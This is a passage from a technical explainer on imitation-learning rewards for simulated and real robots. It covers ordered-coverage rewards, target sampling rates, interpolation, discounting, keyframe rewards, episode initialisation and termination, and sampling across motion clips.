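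TemporalOT, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds limits on timing to optimal transport. It allows agent frame $t$ to match demonstration frame $j$ only if $j$ lies within a window from $t-k$ to $t+k$. A narrow window prevents large changes of order, but it relies on the agent and the expert moving at similar speeds. Huey and colleagues tested a version that also handles a constant difference in speed, but it still did poorly when the difference was uneven. In one test, the video showed an arm grasping a door handle at normal speed and then doing the rest of the task much faster. The reward encouraged the agent to spend an equal share of its time on each frame, so it opened the door too slowly to finish.

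### Checkpoints in order

Another approach is to reward the agent for reaching a series of states in order, regardless of when it reaches each one. Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues used this approach in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (2018) to train agents on three Atari games in which points are very rare. They first trained a network on videos of each game to guess the time between two frames, or between a frame and a snippet of sound. The network learned to give similar descriptions to similar game situations, even when the videos differed in colour and resolution.

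They then took one video of a person playing and placed a checkpoint every 16 frames. The agent earns 0.5 when its screen is similar enough to either of the next two checkpoints, so it can miss one without getting stuck. Waiting at a checkpoint earns nothing more. Instead of a clock, the agent receives its similarity to the next two checkpoints, which guides it toward them.

Trained on this reward alone, without the game's points, the agent averaged 37,233 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an average human player scores 4,743. It also beat the human average on *Pitfall!* (54,912 against 6,464) and *Private Eye* (98,213 against 69,571). The same learning algorithm without a demonstration scored nothing on the first two games.

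In *Montezuma's Revenge* the agent followed the expert's route but learned its own timing for jumps over an enemy. If it had arrived a second later than the expert, a reward tied to the clock would have favoured jumping at the time the expert jumped, regardless of where the enemy was.

### Ordered coverage

Huey and colleagues turn the idea of ordered checkpoints into a smoother reward called ORCA, short for "ordered coverage alignment". It treats every frame of the demonstration as a subgoal. For agent frame $o_t$ and demonstration frame $\tilde o_j$, a closeness score is

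$$P_{t,j} = \exp(-\lambda\, d(o_t, \tilde o_j))$$

where $d$ is the distance between the frames and $\lambda$ sets how fast the score falls. The *coverage* $C_{t,j}$ measures how well the agent has visited the first $j$ demonstration frames in order by time $t$:

$$C_{t,j} = \max\{\,C_{t-1,j},\; C_{t,j-1}\,P_{t,j}\,\}$$

For the first demonstration frame, coverage is simply the best closeness so far. For later frames, the product is high only if the agent is close to frame $j$ now and has already covered the earlier ones. The maximum means that the agent keeps its credit after moving on. If the demonstration has $N$ frames, the reward is

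$$R_t = C_{t,N-1}\,P_{t,N}$$

The last factor measures how close the agent currently is to the final frame. Without it, an agent could touch the goal once, leave, and keep earning full reward.

With $\lambda = 1$, the two agents on the line now get very different totals. The sensible agent earns 1 for each of its five frames at the goal and about 5.5 overall. The stalling agent earns only $e^{-2}$, about 0.14, for each frame at position 2 and about 1.2 overall.

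Huey and colleagues tested ORCA on ten tasks in Meta-world, a set of simulated robot-arm problems, using one video per task. They kept the first fifth of each video at its original speed and made the rest five to ten times faster. They also trained a simulated humanoid to move its arms into four poses, using ten images interpolated between the start and the goal. The score counts the time steps on which the agent has succeeded, so finishing early raises the score. It is reported as a fraction of the expert's score in Meta-world and as a count out of 120 steps in the humanoid tasks.

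| Reward | Meta-world, uneven speed | Meta-world, matching speed | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 | 0.21 | 5.1 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 | 0.47 | 14.7 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 | 6.55 |
| Distance threshold for each subgoal | 0.16 | 0.26 | 10.4 |
| ORCA without pretraining | 0.49 | 0.33 | 62.7 |
| ORCA with pretraining | 0.50 | 0.57 | 43.3 |

ORCA's headline results are its improvements over TemporalOT, from 0.11 to 0.50 in Meta-world and from 6.55 to 43.3 on the humanoid. TemporalOT is a weak baseline on the humanoid, where plain optimal transport scored 14.7, but ORCA still scored about three times as high as plain optimal transport.

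For pretraining, the agent uses the time-aligned TemporalOT reward for the first half of training, then switches to ORCA. This addresses a weakness of ORCA, which gives some credit for partly covering an early frame, so an agent can skip a crucial step and make up for it later. In the stick task, the arm started close to the stick. Without pretraining, it went straight to the bottle and pushed it without picking up the stick. Pretraining made the agent spend time on every stage first, and ORCA then improved on that behavior.

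Whether pretraining helps depends on how well the time-aligned reward works. When the video's speed matched the agent's, pretraining raised the average from 0.33 to 0.57. With uneven speeds, it barely changed the average, though it greatly improved the stick task and hurt door opening. On the humanoid, TemporalOT failed almost completely, and pretraining with it left less time to train with ORCA.

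An agent trained with ORCA still needs some information about time, because its reward depends on what it has already done, which the current state may not reveal. In Meta-world, Huey and colleagues therefore included the fraction of the episode that had passed in the policy's input. This fraction is only a rough guide to progress, since two agents can be at different stages of the task after the same number of steps.

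### When the timing is part of the task

Gravity fixes some of a motion's timing. A body that leaves the ground and lands at the same height after $t$ seconds must rise by $gt^2/8$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Half a second in the air requires a rise of about 31 cm, and one second requires 1.23 metres. An agent can pause before a backflip, but it can't perform the flip at half speed without jumping four times as high.

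Speeding up has limits too. *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit* (2026) includes a test of a humanoid robot's tracking policy on a jog with a 180-degree turn. The robot fell when the researchers played the whole reference at double speed. It finished a version 1.84 times as fast overall that stayed within what the controller could follow, though the lower overall speed may also have helped.

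In other tasks, something outside the body sets the timing. Peng and colleagues trained a character to throw a ball that the simulator releases at a fixed moment. If the character copies the pitching motion perfectly but late, the ball leaves before the arm has come forward. A dancer who performs every step in order but half a second behind the music has also failed, but a reward based on time warping or ordered coverage could still score that performance highly.

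The enemy in *Montezuma's Revenge* limits when the agent can move, but it is visible on the screen, so the agent can learn when to jump without following the expert's timing. A dancing robot that cannot hear the music can get the beat only from the reference trajectory. If the designer relaxes the requirement to match that trajectory's timing, the reward no longer measures whether the robot keeps time with the music.

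## How does the target sampling rate change what is learned?

Even a reward that enforces the expert's timing can do so only at moments that have a target. A dancer moves continuously, but a reference trajectory is a list of separate poses. The time between successive poses is the *target interval*, and its inverse is the *target sampling rate*. At 30 targets a second, the interval is about 33 milliseconds.

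### Six different rates

The parts of a tracking system run at different rates. In DeepMimic, the policy acts 30 times a second and the simulator updates the physics 1,200 times a second, so each action lasts 40 physics updates. During those updates, a motor controller at each joint pulls the joint towards the angle the action specifies. The program computes the reward once per action. The policy's input includes the phase but not the targets.

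The rates can be further apart than this. In *RobotKeyframing*, Zargarbashi, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot to reach specified positions and poses at specified times. Each such target is called a *keyframe*, and the poses leading up to it are not specified.

| Rate | What it measures | Value for Zargarbashi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Frames captured | Motion capture of dogs, converted to a new frame rate |
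| Stored reference | Poses in the processed data | 50 per second |
| Control | Actions by the policy | 50 per second |
| Physics simulation | Updates of the simulator | 200 per second |
| Reward | Chances to earn reward | 50 per second for natural movement, but only one every 0.5 to 1 second for reaching a keyframe |
| Targets shown to the policy | Spacing of the targets in its input | Up to five keyframes, 0.5 to 1 second apart |

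Fifty actions a second is also common in humanoid tracking. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) uses that rate, with four physics updates per action.

The camera's frame rate, the number of poses stored per second and the rate at which the program computes the reward can each change without changing the others. If a camera records 120 frames a second and the program computes the reward 30 times a second, three out of four frames never serve as targets. A faster camera would add no position targets, though it could change the target velocities, which the program estimates from neighbouring frames. The program can compute a reward 50 times a second from 10 stored poses a second if it repeats each pose or interpolates between poses.

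### What happens between sparse targets

Suppose an expert moves a hand around a circle of radius $r$, and the reference trajectory contains $n$ evenly spaced points on it. An agent that moves in a straight line from each target to the next matches every target exactly. Halfway between two targets, it is inside the circle by

$$r\left(1-\cos\tfrac{\pi}{n}\right)$$

On a circle of radius 1 metre, the largest gap between the circle and the straight line joining neighbouring targets is 7.6 cm with 8 evenly spaced targets and 0.5 cm with 30. Doubling the number of targets cuts the gap to about a quarter.

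If the agent earns tracking reward only at the targets, following the circle and moving in straight lines between targets earn the same amount, so the rest of the reward determines which path the agent learns. A penalty on distance travelled favours the straight lines, while a penalty on abrupt changes of action favours a rounder path, because with 8 targets the straight-line agent has to turn 45° at each one.

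Smoothness penalties shape the motion even when there is a target at every step. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), a humanoid tracking policy trained without its smoothness penalties tracked its targets more closely, but a measure of how sharply its actions changed rose from 0.54 to 1.46. When targets are dense, the tracking reward limits how far a smoothness penalty can pull the agent off the path, but there is no tracking reward between sparse targets to limit that pull.

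Target velocities can help if they come from the original recording. At each of the 8 targets, the circle's direction differs by 22.5° from that of the straight line to the next target, so a velocity term would penalize following the straight line. But if the program estimates velocity from the difference between consecutive sparse targets, the target velocity points along the straight line, and the velocity term rewards following it.

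Dense targets don't guarantee a round path, because the path also depends on how much error the reward tolerates. Under DeepMimic's formula, a hand 7.6 cm out of place lowers the total reward by only about 0.03 out of 1.

Sparse targets can also misrepresent a repeating motion. If the targets for DeepMimic's 0.80-second running cycle are 0.80 seconds apart, they all show the limbs in the same pose, and a character that holds its limbs still matches every one. If they are 0.70 seconds apart, each shows the run seven-eighths of a cycle further on than the last, which looks the same as one-eighth of a cycle back. Limbs that slowly go through the cycle in reverse would match those targets. This effect, called *aliasing*, also makes wagon wheels in films sometimes seem to turn backwards. Avoiding it for a steady oscillation requires more than two targets per cycle. Velocities from the original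 recording would also reveal the error in most poses.

When only a few targets can be used, placing them at informative moments may work better than spacing them evenly. *Keyframe-Guided Structured Rewards for Reinforcement Learning in Long-Horizon Laboratory Robotics* (2026) compares keyframes chosen from the robot's motion with samples evenly spaced in time, and concludes that the motion-based choice is indispensable. The comparison measured how well the keyframes captured the steps of a laboratory procedure, not how well a robot trained on each set performed.

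### Holding a target or filling in the gap

A program that computes a reward at every control step needs a target at every step. If the stored targets are more than one step apart, the simplest solution is to hold each one until the next is due.

When the target stands still between updates, the reward favours jerky movement over an accurate copy of the expert. Suppose the expert's hand moves steadily at 1 metre per second and the target updates every 0.1 seconds. An agent that copies the hand perfectly is level with the target at each update, then moves up to 10 cm ahead of it before the next. Its root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) is 5.8 cm. An agent that makes the same movement 0.05 seconds late has an error of only 2.9 cm, and one that jumps to each new target and waits there has no error. A real arm can't jump 10 cm in an instant, but the reward still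 favours a burst of speed after each update followed by a pause.

If the program instead holds the *next* target and rewards the agent at every step for being near it, the agent gets more reward by hurrying there and waiting. Rewarding the agent only at the scheduled moment removes that incentive but also removes the guidance along the way.

Interpolation replaces the held target with a moving one. In the example, linear interpolation recovers the expert's steady movement exactly, so the perfect copy now earns the full reward. On the circle, however, linear interpolation turns the reference trajectory into an octagon, so an agent that follows the true circle is up to 7.6 cm from its target and loses reward. When the agent was rewarded only at the eight targets, it could move in straight lines between them without losing reward. With interpolation, it earns more by doing so than by following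 the circle.

A smooth cubic curve through the same eight points stays within about 1 mm of the circle. The fit is close because a circle has no sudden changes. If the hand strikes a drum between two targets, a smooth curve through the targets will miss the strike.

Interpolated references can still be good enough to learn from. Peng and colleagues had no motion capture for their simulated T-Rex and dragon, so they used keyframed animation, in which an artist sets the main poses and the frames between them are filled in by interpolation. The trained characters earned 98% and 99% of the maximum reward for walking. Those figures measure how closely the characters matched the animation, and a real animal of that shape might walk differently.

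A designer can also give interpolated targets less weight. *SutureFormer* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict the path of a surgeon's needle in video. Surgical experts marked the needle's position in nine frames of each path, and a cubic curve supplied the rest. In the reward, marked frames had a weight of 1 and interpolated frames had weights from about 0.73 to 0.95, depending on how close they were to a marked frame. The model's average error was less than half that of the best alternative method, but Liu and colleagues did not test it without the interpolation or the weights, so how much either contributed is unknown.

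### Why denser targets can be noisier

More targets reduce corner-cutting, but they can make the target velocities worse. To estimate a velocity, the program subtracts one position from the next and divides by the time between them. If each position has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and there are $f$ frames a second, the standard deviation of the velocity error is

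$$\sqrt{2}\,\sigma f$$

With 5 mm of position noise, the velocity error is 0.21 metres per second at 30 frames a second and 0.85 at 120. The position error is the same at both rates, but at 120 it is divided by a shorter time. Acceleration error grows with the square of the frame rate, so the same noise produces an error of 11 metres per second squared at 30 frames a second and 176 at 120, which is about 18 times the acceleration due to gravity.

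Noise of this size could make a velocity reward useless. Suppose every joint angle in a recording has a random error of 1°. A character that copied the expert's true motion perfectly would typically get a DeepMimic velocity score of about 0.52 with targets from 30 frames a second, and practically zero with targets from 120. At 120 frames a second, the agent would also get almost no guidance from the score, because the exponential is nearly flat that far from the target.

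These figures assume that the error in one frame is unrelated to the error in the next. A marker that has slipped 5 mm and stays there adds almost nothing to the velocity error. Designers can also smooth the recording first, or keep all 120 position targets and estimate velocity over a longer span. Velocities estimated over 1/30 of a second have the smaller error at any recording rate, but they blur very fast movements.

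### When the control rate rises as well

To have the agent meet 120 targets a second, one per action, a designer must also raise the control rate to 120 actions a second. This changes the learning problem even if the demonstration stays the same.

One effect of a higher sampling rate is that later rewards count for less, because the discount factor applies once per step. With a discount of 0.99, a reward for landing a 1.75-second backflip would be discounted at take-off to 59% of its full value at 30 steps a second, and to 12% at 120. At the higher rate, the agent would have much less reason to jump in a way that makes a good landing possible.

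The remedy is to define the discount per second and convert it to a per-step value. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) does this "to prevent unfair shortsightedness". In *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a discount of 0.25 per second becomes about 0.95 per 40-millisecond step. An agent acting 120 times a second needs a discount of about 0.9975 per step to look as far ahead in time as one using 0.99 at 30 steps a second. However, *ACERAC* (2021) notes that larger discount factors make learning harder for most algorithms.

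At 120 steps a second, the agent also collects four times as many tracking rewards in the same time, so a single bonus for completing the task counts for a quarter as much relative to them. The 2019 work on Q-learning also describes multiplying each reward by the length of the step, which keeps the total reward per second the same. A one-off bonus should not be scaled, since it doesn't become more frequent.

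Faster control can also make random exploration less effective. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) gives the example of an agent that moves left or right at one unit per second for two seconds, choosing at random at each step. It gets a reward only if it ends at least one unit from the start. With two choices a second, it succeeds 62.5% of the time. With ten, it succeeds about 4% of the time, and with twenty about 0.2%, because the movements increasingly cancel out. An agent with a tracking reward at every step is less affected, since it doesn't have to reach a distant goal by chance to get any reward.

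The best control rate for a robot depends on the task and the algorithm, and it may not be the best target rate. In *Hold My Beer* (2025), a humanoid that had to keep its hands steady recovered from a push in 0.17 seconds instead of 0.60 when its upper body's control rate was raised from 33 to 100 actions a second. But *Tune to Learn* (2026) found that a lower rate reduced rapid oscillation when policies moved from simulation to real robots, probably because the joints had time to settle before the next action. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that holding an action for longer makes its effect easier to detect.

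### Rewards given only at keyframes

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to change only the target interval of a tracking reward. Corner-cutting, aliasing, the advantage of jumping and waiting, and noisy target velocities follow from the formulas, but how much each affects a trained robot is uncertain. The closest experiments give part of the reward only at keyframes, but they also change other things.

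RobotKeyframing gives the reward for reaching a keyframe only at that keyframe's scheduled step. Two other rewards apply at every step. One favours smooth control, and the other is higher when a separate network rates the robot's movement as similar to the recorded movement of dogs. The keyframes therefore set the robot's targets at the scheduled steps, and the other two rewards shape its movement towards them.

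Spacing the keyframes further apart shrinks the keyframe reward relative to the every-step rewards, even if the designer doesn't change any weights. Suppose each reward is at most 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99. When the next keyframe is 50 steps away, its reward is worth at most 0.61 after discounting, while one of the every-step rewards can add up to 39.5 by then. At 100 steps, the figures are 0.37 and 63.4, so the ratio between them falls from about 1/65 to 1/173.

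Zargarbashi and colleagues addressed this by using a separate *critic* for each group of rewards. A critic is a second network that many algorithms train to predict future reward, so that they can judge actions by comparing what happened with the prediction. The researchers rescaled each group's results to a common spread before combining them, so a rare reward could have as much influence as a frequent one.

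The researchers tuned the weights for keyframes 25 to 50 steps apart, then trained new policies with gaps of 50 to 75 and 75 to 100 steps without retuning. With a single critic, the reward rose much later in training when the gaps were longer. With several critics, the policies learned about as fast at every gap length. This is good evidence that sparse rewards can slow learning by becoming too small a part of the total. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward's target interval, because the robot also saw different goals and had to plan further ahead.

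*BFMTrack* (Rupf, Serifi and colleagues, 2026) fills the gaps between keyframes using a policy that has already learned a wide range of human-like movements. A list of 256 numbers, called a *latent*, determines which behaviour the policy produces. To follow a new motion, the method leaves the policy unchanged and searches for a good sequence of latents by trying many in simulation. The tracking reward is zero between keyframes, so many sequences can earn the same score.

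The researchers tested median keyframe spacings of 0.13, 0.33, 0.67 and 1.0 seconds, choosing keyframes at moments when the motion was unusually fast or slow for that part of the recording. Holding one latent until the next keyframe worked reasonably well when keyframes were close together, but worse as they grew sparser, because the behaviour changed abruptly at each keyframe. They got better results in most cases by starting from a gradual blend of latents and trying variations that changed smoothly over time. This suggests that sparse keyframes need a good source of in-between motion. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reward spacing, because the starting sequence of latents also depended on the keyframes.

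Huang and colleagues made the most direct comparison between keyframe and per-step rewards. Their AdaMimic system rewards the robot's joint angles and the relative positions of its body parts at every step, but rewards the body's position in the world only at keyframes such as take-off and landing. The researchers can therefore stretch a recorded jump to cover more ground without specifying exactly where the body should be in mid-air.

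In simulation, the full AdaMimic system had an error of 95 mm at keyframes, compared with 115 mm for a version with a position target at every step. Their success rates were almost the same. Without the networks that adjust timing and correct actions, AdaMimic was less accurate than a DeepMimic-style system with per-step rewards. Huang and colleagues describe this as a comparison between editing keyframes and editing every frame, so the reference trajectory probably changed along with the reward. A plausible explanation is that fewer position targets help only when the agent can use the extra freedom, for example by spending longer in the air.

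### Showing the policy fewer targets

*PLAT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a dense reward during training but gives its humanoid policy only sparse targets. The policy receives the robot's current state, one future keyframe and the time left to reach it. The keyframe is between 1 and 50 control steps ahead, and when that time runs out, the policy receives another.

Training has three stages. First, a policy learns ordinary tracking, with a new target at every step. It then acts as a teacher for a second policy, the student, which receives only keyframes. An extra network receives all the poses between now and the keyframe and condenses them into a latent. The student learns to predict a similar latent from the keyframe alone, so it can fill in a likely motion after the extra network is removed. Finally, reinforcement learning trains a small network to correct the latent. The reward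 here still includes dense tracking terms, along with terms for reaching keyframes on time and moving smoothly.

A keyframe counted as reached if the robot came close enough during the last three steps before the deadline. The experiments compared PLAT with three policies built for dense targets.

| Policy | Keyframes reached |
|---|---|
| PLAT | 86.4% |
| SONIC | 78.9% |
| Tracking policy trained from scratch | 76.3% |
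| TWIST2 | 49.5% |

Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) designed SONIC to receive a sequence of upcoming poses, but for the score here it received only the keyframe. With its normal input, it tracked 97 to 99% of unseen motions in three test sets, though under a different definition of success. The policy trained from scratch is also a dense tracker, and it served as PLAT's teacher. The table therefore compares a policy trained for sparse targets with dense trackers, and it doesn't compare dense rewards with sparse ones.

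Wang and colleagues' tests of individual parts of their method are more informative. A student that learned from the teacher without the latent reached 75.6% of keyframes. Adding the latent raised this to 83.4%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 86.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the latent, which helped the student learn about the poses between keyframes.

When reinforcement learning could change the whole policy instead of only correcting the latent, the success rate fell to 12.9%. Wang and colleagues think the unrestricted updates destroyed what the student had learned from its teacher. They don't report using a different reward for this version, so sparse rewards alone probably don't explain the drop. The 86.4% score covers only the last three steps before each deadline, so it is also weak evidence of how the robot moved between keyframes.

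## Which parts of the demonstration does the agent practise?

Even when a reference trajectory has a target at every control step, the agent may learn nothing about most of them. For example, it gets a score for a landing only in training episodes that reach the landing. Where each episode starts and what ends it therefore matter a great deal, although neither is part of the reward formula.

### Starting in the middle

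Starting every episode at the beginning of the recording is the obvious choice, but it can leave the agent with very little practice at the end. Suppose an untrained character has a 10% chance of falling at each control step. DeepMimic's backflip lasts about 52 steps, and only 1.5% of episodes would reach step 40.

DeepMimic instead uses *reference state initialisation*, which works as follows:

1. The training program picks a moment in the recording, with every moment equally likely.
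2. It puts the character in the recorded pose for that moment, with matching velocities, and sets the phase to the same point.
3. The policy takes over, and the reward compares the character with the targets that follow.

With the same 10% chance of falling, about 19% of episodes would now include step 40.

Peng and colleagues give two reasons why this helps with a backflip. A character that can't land earns less by jumping than by staying on the ground, so it needs to learn the landing first. It also can't discover that turning over in mid-air earns a high reward until it gets there, which takes a well-coordinated jump. An episode that starts in mid-air avoids both problems.

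The method requires putting the agent into any recorded state, which is easy in a simulator and hard with a physical robot. The agent must also cope with states that differ slightly from the recording, because its own jump won't bring it to exactly the recorded mid-air pose. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) adds small random disturbances to each starting state for robustness.

Demonstration states can help even without a tracking reward. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, rewarded their agent only with the game's own points. Episodes first started near the end of the recording, and the starting point moved earlier whenever at least 20% of attempts matched or beat the demonstrator's score for the rest of the game. If a reward requires choosing correctly between two actions 20 times in a row, random play needs about a million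 steps to find it, while working backwards takes a few hundred. The agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration.

Salimans and Chen found it vital to move the starting point backwards gradually, whereas DeepMimic does well with random starting points. This is probably because a tracking reward arrives at every step, so the agent gets some guidance wherever it starts. In the game, most starting points are far from the next reward.

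### Stopping after a fall

*Early termination* ends an episode when the agent fails. In DeepMimic, failure means that certain body parts, such as the torso or head, touch the ground, and the character then gets no reward for the rest of the episode. This discourages falling and prevents the training data from consisting largely of useless experience in which the character struggles on the floor.

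Peng and colleagues retrained policies for four skills with one of the two features switched off. They tested every policy from a fixed starting state and let episodes continue after a fall, so these scores can't be compared with the 0.729 given earlier for the backflip.

| Training | Backflip | Sideflip | Spinkick | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.791 | 0.823 | 0.848 | 0.980 |
| Without reference state initialisation | 0.730 | 0.717 | 0.858 | 0.981 |
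| Without early termination | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.974 |

The character trained without reference state initialisation never learned to backflip. It made a small backward hop and stayed upright. It still scored nearly as well as the character trained with this initialisation, probably because much of the recording shows the person preparing to jump and recovering afterwards.

When DeepMimic trained without early termination, some characters fell over and mimed the motion while lying on the ground. Joint angles and velocities carry three-quarters of the weight in its reward, and a character on its back can still match many of them. The low scores made this failure easy to detect.

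Most of these figures come from a single training run, so the spinkick's small advantage without initialisation means little, though Peng and colleagues saw consistent behaviour when they repeated runs.

The reward was correctly higher for the full backflip than for the hop or the miming. The agents learned the hop and the miming because their practice didn't lead them to anything better. A designer who saw the hop and adjusted the reward's weights might have been working on the wrong part of the system.

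### How far may the agent stray?

Many current systems also end an episode when the agent is too far from its target, even if it hasn't fallen. Liao and colleagues do so when the height or tilt of the robot's main body, or the height of a hand or foot, differs too much from the reference. A rule like this could end the episode during the backward hop, because the character is upright when the target is upside down.

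It is less clear how strict the limit should be. *Self-Imitation Learning of Locomotion Movements through Termination Curriculum* (Babadi, Naderi and Hämäläinen, 2019) relaxes it during training. An episode ends when the reward for a single step drops below a threshold, which starts at 0.75 and is lowered to 0.5, so early practice stays close to the reference trajectory.

*KungfuAthleteBot* does the opposite, starting with loose limits and tightening them later. On a 360-degree side flip, a policy trained under the tighter limits from the start got stuck at a reward of 7.8, while the staged version reached 54.6. The stages also differed in other ways, including their reward terms, so the limits may not explain the whole gap.

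The two approaches may suit different reference motions. Babadi and colleagues generated their walking motions in a physics simulator, so the character could certainly perform them. The side flip was reconstructed from video, and the robot may have been unable to follow it exactly. A strict limit on deviation from an impossible motion ends every attempt, including those that might have led to a workable flip.

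Even with good recordings, there is a trade-off between success rate and accuracy. In *ComplexMimic*, Pan and Zhao (2026) trained simulated characters to move through cluttered rooms. Looser limits gave the characters more freedom to avoid collisions and raised the success rate, but the characters copied the recorded motion less accurately. Pan and Zhao therefore train one policy with a strict limit and another with a limit at least twice as loose, then train a third to imitate both.

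Early termination also prevents the agent from learning to get up. To teach recovery, *KungfuAthleteBot* starts some episodes with the robot on the ground and allows up to three seconds of bad tracking before termination. In a test without this allowance, episodes ended after one step.

### Why the sign of the reward matters

When an episode ends early, the agent gets zero reward for the remaining steps. If each of 100 remaining steps would give a reward of −0.5, ending the episode raises the agent's total reward by 50. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, each step gives 0.5 instead, and ending the episode lowers the total by 50. Adding a constant would make no difference if all episodes had the same length, but with early termination it can reverse whether the agent learns to end episodes or continue them.

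DeepMimic's always-positive scores therefore favour staying up, but many robot systems also subtract penalties, for example for jerky actions. If the penalties exceed the tracking score, the step's total is negative, and an agent facing many such steps can score higher by falling. This is most likely early in training, when tracking scores are still low.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) analyses the same problem in *adversarial imitation learning*, where a network called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a state and action came from the expert. The agent gets a higher reward when $D$ is high. One common reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and another is $\log D$, which is never positive.

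A reward that is never negative can lead an agent to delay reaching the goal. In Kostrikov and colleagues' example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. Another agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The reward from the discriminator is about 0.30 for moving from 1 to 2, 0.48 for reaching the goal, and zero for going back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06.

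A tracking reward with a fixed clock gives the agent less opportunity to do this, because an agent that goes back misses its current target and the recording ends on schedule anyway. The untimed rewards described earlier need a separate safeguard, such as giving reward only once per checkpoint.

Kostrikov and colleagues also tested how much an agent can learn from the reward's sign alone. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so that every step earned the same positive reward. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning. The reward contained no information about the expert, and the agent had learned only to keep the episode going. A decent score on a task where falling ends the episode is therefore weak evidence that an imitation reward works.

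Their solution is to treat "the episode is over" as a state with its own learned reward. The discriminator can then learn to reward being finished if expert episodes end at a goal, or to penalise it if only the agent's failures end episodes. On simulated robot-arm tasks with 600 human demonstrations, the never-negative reward failed completely without this change, while the corrected method learned quickly. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that learning can still be hindered when an episode can end in several ways, only some of which complete the task.

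### Choosing among many clips

Training a policy to follow thousands of clips requires a rule for choosing the clip as well as the starting moment. If every clip is equally likely, each second of a two-second clip gets 90 times as much practice as each second of a three-minute one. Choosing clips in proportion to their length removes this imbalance, but the agent then spends much of its time on movements it has already learned.

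Designers therefore often favour the parts where the agent does badly. *Physics-Based Motion Tracking of Contact-Rich Interacting Characters* (2026) compares four rules for choosing clips. Choosing uniformly gave the lowest success rate, 74.4%. Favouring clips with low success rates was substantially better, and favouring those with low tracking rewards was slightly better still.

Liao and colleagues apply the idea within long recordings. They divide a recording into $S$ one-second bins and keep a smoothed failure rate $\bar r_s$ for each. The probability of starting in bin $s$ is

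$$p'_s = \frac{\lambda}{S} + (1-\lambda)\,p_s, \qquad p_s \propto \sum_{u=0}^{K-1}\alpha^u\,\bar r_{s+u}$$

The sum covers the bin itself and the next few, with $\alpha$ giving less weight to bins further ahead. So a robot that keeps failing at a cartwheel also practises the run-up, where the mistake may have begun. The share $\lambda$ of uniform sampling ensures that the policy still practises easier parts and doesn't forget them.

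Failure-weighted sampling made a large difference on long recordings. With uniform sampling, policies for two dances and a fighting sequence still couldn't complete them after 30,000 training iterations, stalling at a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a balance. With failure-weighted sampling, they succeeded after 8,000 to 10,000. For two short motions, it cut the iterations needed from 3,000 to 1,500 and from 2,800 to 1,800. The test covered only five motions, but it suggests that a few hard seconds can hold up training on a recording several minutes long.

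The result also depends on what counts as a failure. If only falls count, a character that hops instead of flipping never fails, so the sampler doesn't give the flip more practice. *Stubborn* (2026) uses the average tracking error instead. Its episodes end only with some probability when the error is large, which makes the number of early endings a less reliable sign of difficulty.

### Do impossible clips absorb practice?

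A high failure rate can mean that a clip is hard or that it is impossible. Suppose 5 out of 100 clips are impossible, and the agent's failure rate on each of the others has fallen to 5%. Sampling clips in proportion to failure rate would then give the impossible ones 51% of all practice, and their share would keep growing as the agent improved on the rest.

*X-WBC* (2026), a tracking system for several humanoid robots, has three safeguards: a cap on failure rates at 50 times the average, 10% uniform sampling, and the removal of any bin that fails at least 98% of the time. In the example, the cap would have no effect, because the impossible clips fail only about ten times as often as the average. With uniform sampling, those clips would still take up 47% of the practice. Removal would solve the problem, but it could discard a hard motion before the agent had time to learn it.

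Pan and Zhao's sampler uses progress as well as failure to choose clips. If the agent's return on a clip has stopped improving, the sampler chooses that clip less often. This can distinguish a hard clip from an impossible one, as long as the agent makes some visible progress on the hard one.

The most direct evidence comes from a backflip in *KungfuAthleteBot*. Error-driven sampling kept restarting the robot from mid-air poses it couldn't physically continue from, and episodes stayed short. Favouring low-speed starting poses, mostly before and after the jump, produced usable tracking much earlier. In *DeepMimic*, mid-air starts helped. The results probably differ because of the quality of the reference, since *DeepMimic* used motion capture and this backflip came from video. The comparison covers only one motion, and favouring low-speed starts could give the robot too little practice at a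 mid-air phase that is feasible.

In *LIMMT*, Guan, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing clips altogether. They trained Any2Track, a humanoid tracking system, on different selections from AMASS, a motion-capture collection with about 14,000 training clips. Every policy trained for the same number of simulation steps, and each result is an average of ten runs.

| Training clips | Test motions completed | Average body-position error |
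|---|---|---|
| All | 94.2% | 39 mm |
| All that passed a physics check | 95.4% | 34 mm |
| Selected 10% | 95.9% | 30 mm |
| Selected 3% | 95.6% | 30 mm |
| Random 3% | 83.8% | 159 mm |

To select the 10% and 3% subsets, Guan and colleagues applied the physics check and then favoured variety and energetic movement. The physics check alone raised the completion rate by about as much as results typically varied between runs, but it reduced position error more clearly. The bad clips may have taken up practice time, taught the policy something harmful, or both. The experiment can't separate these effects.

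Some physically impossible clips were worth keeping. Guan and colleagues ranked the clips by one measure at a time, removed the worst 10% and retrained the policy. Removing clips in which the body floated or the feet slid improved the results. Removing clips that most exceeded the robot's joint-speed limits made the results worse, perhaps because the robot can learn from a fast movement even if it can only perform a slower version.

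## What if the learner cannot, or should not, copy the demonstration exactly?

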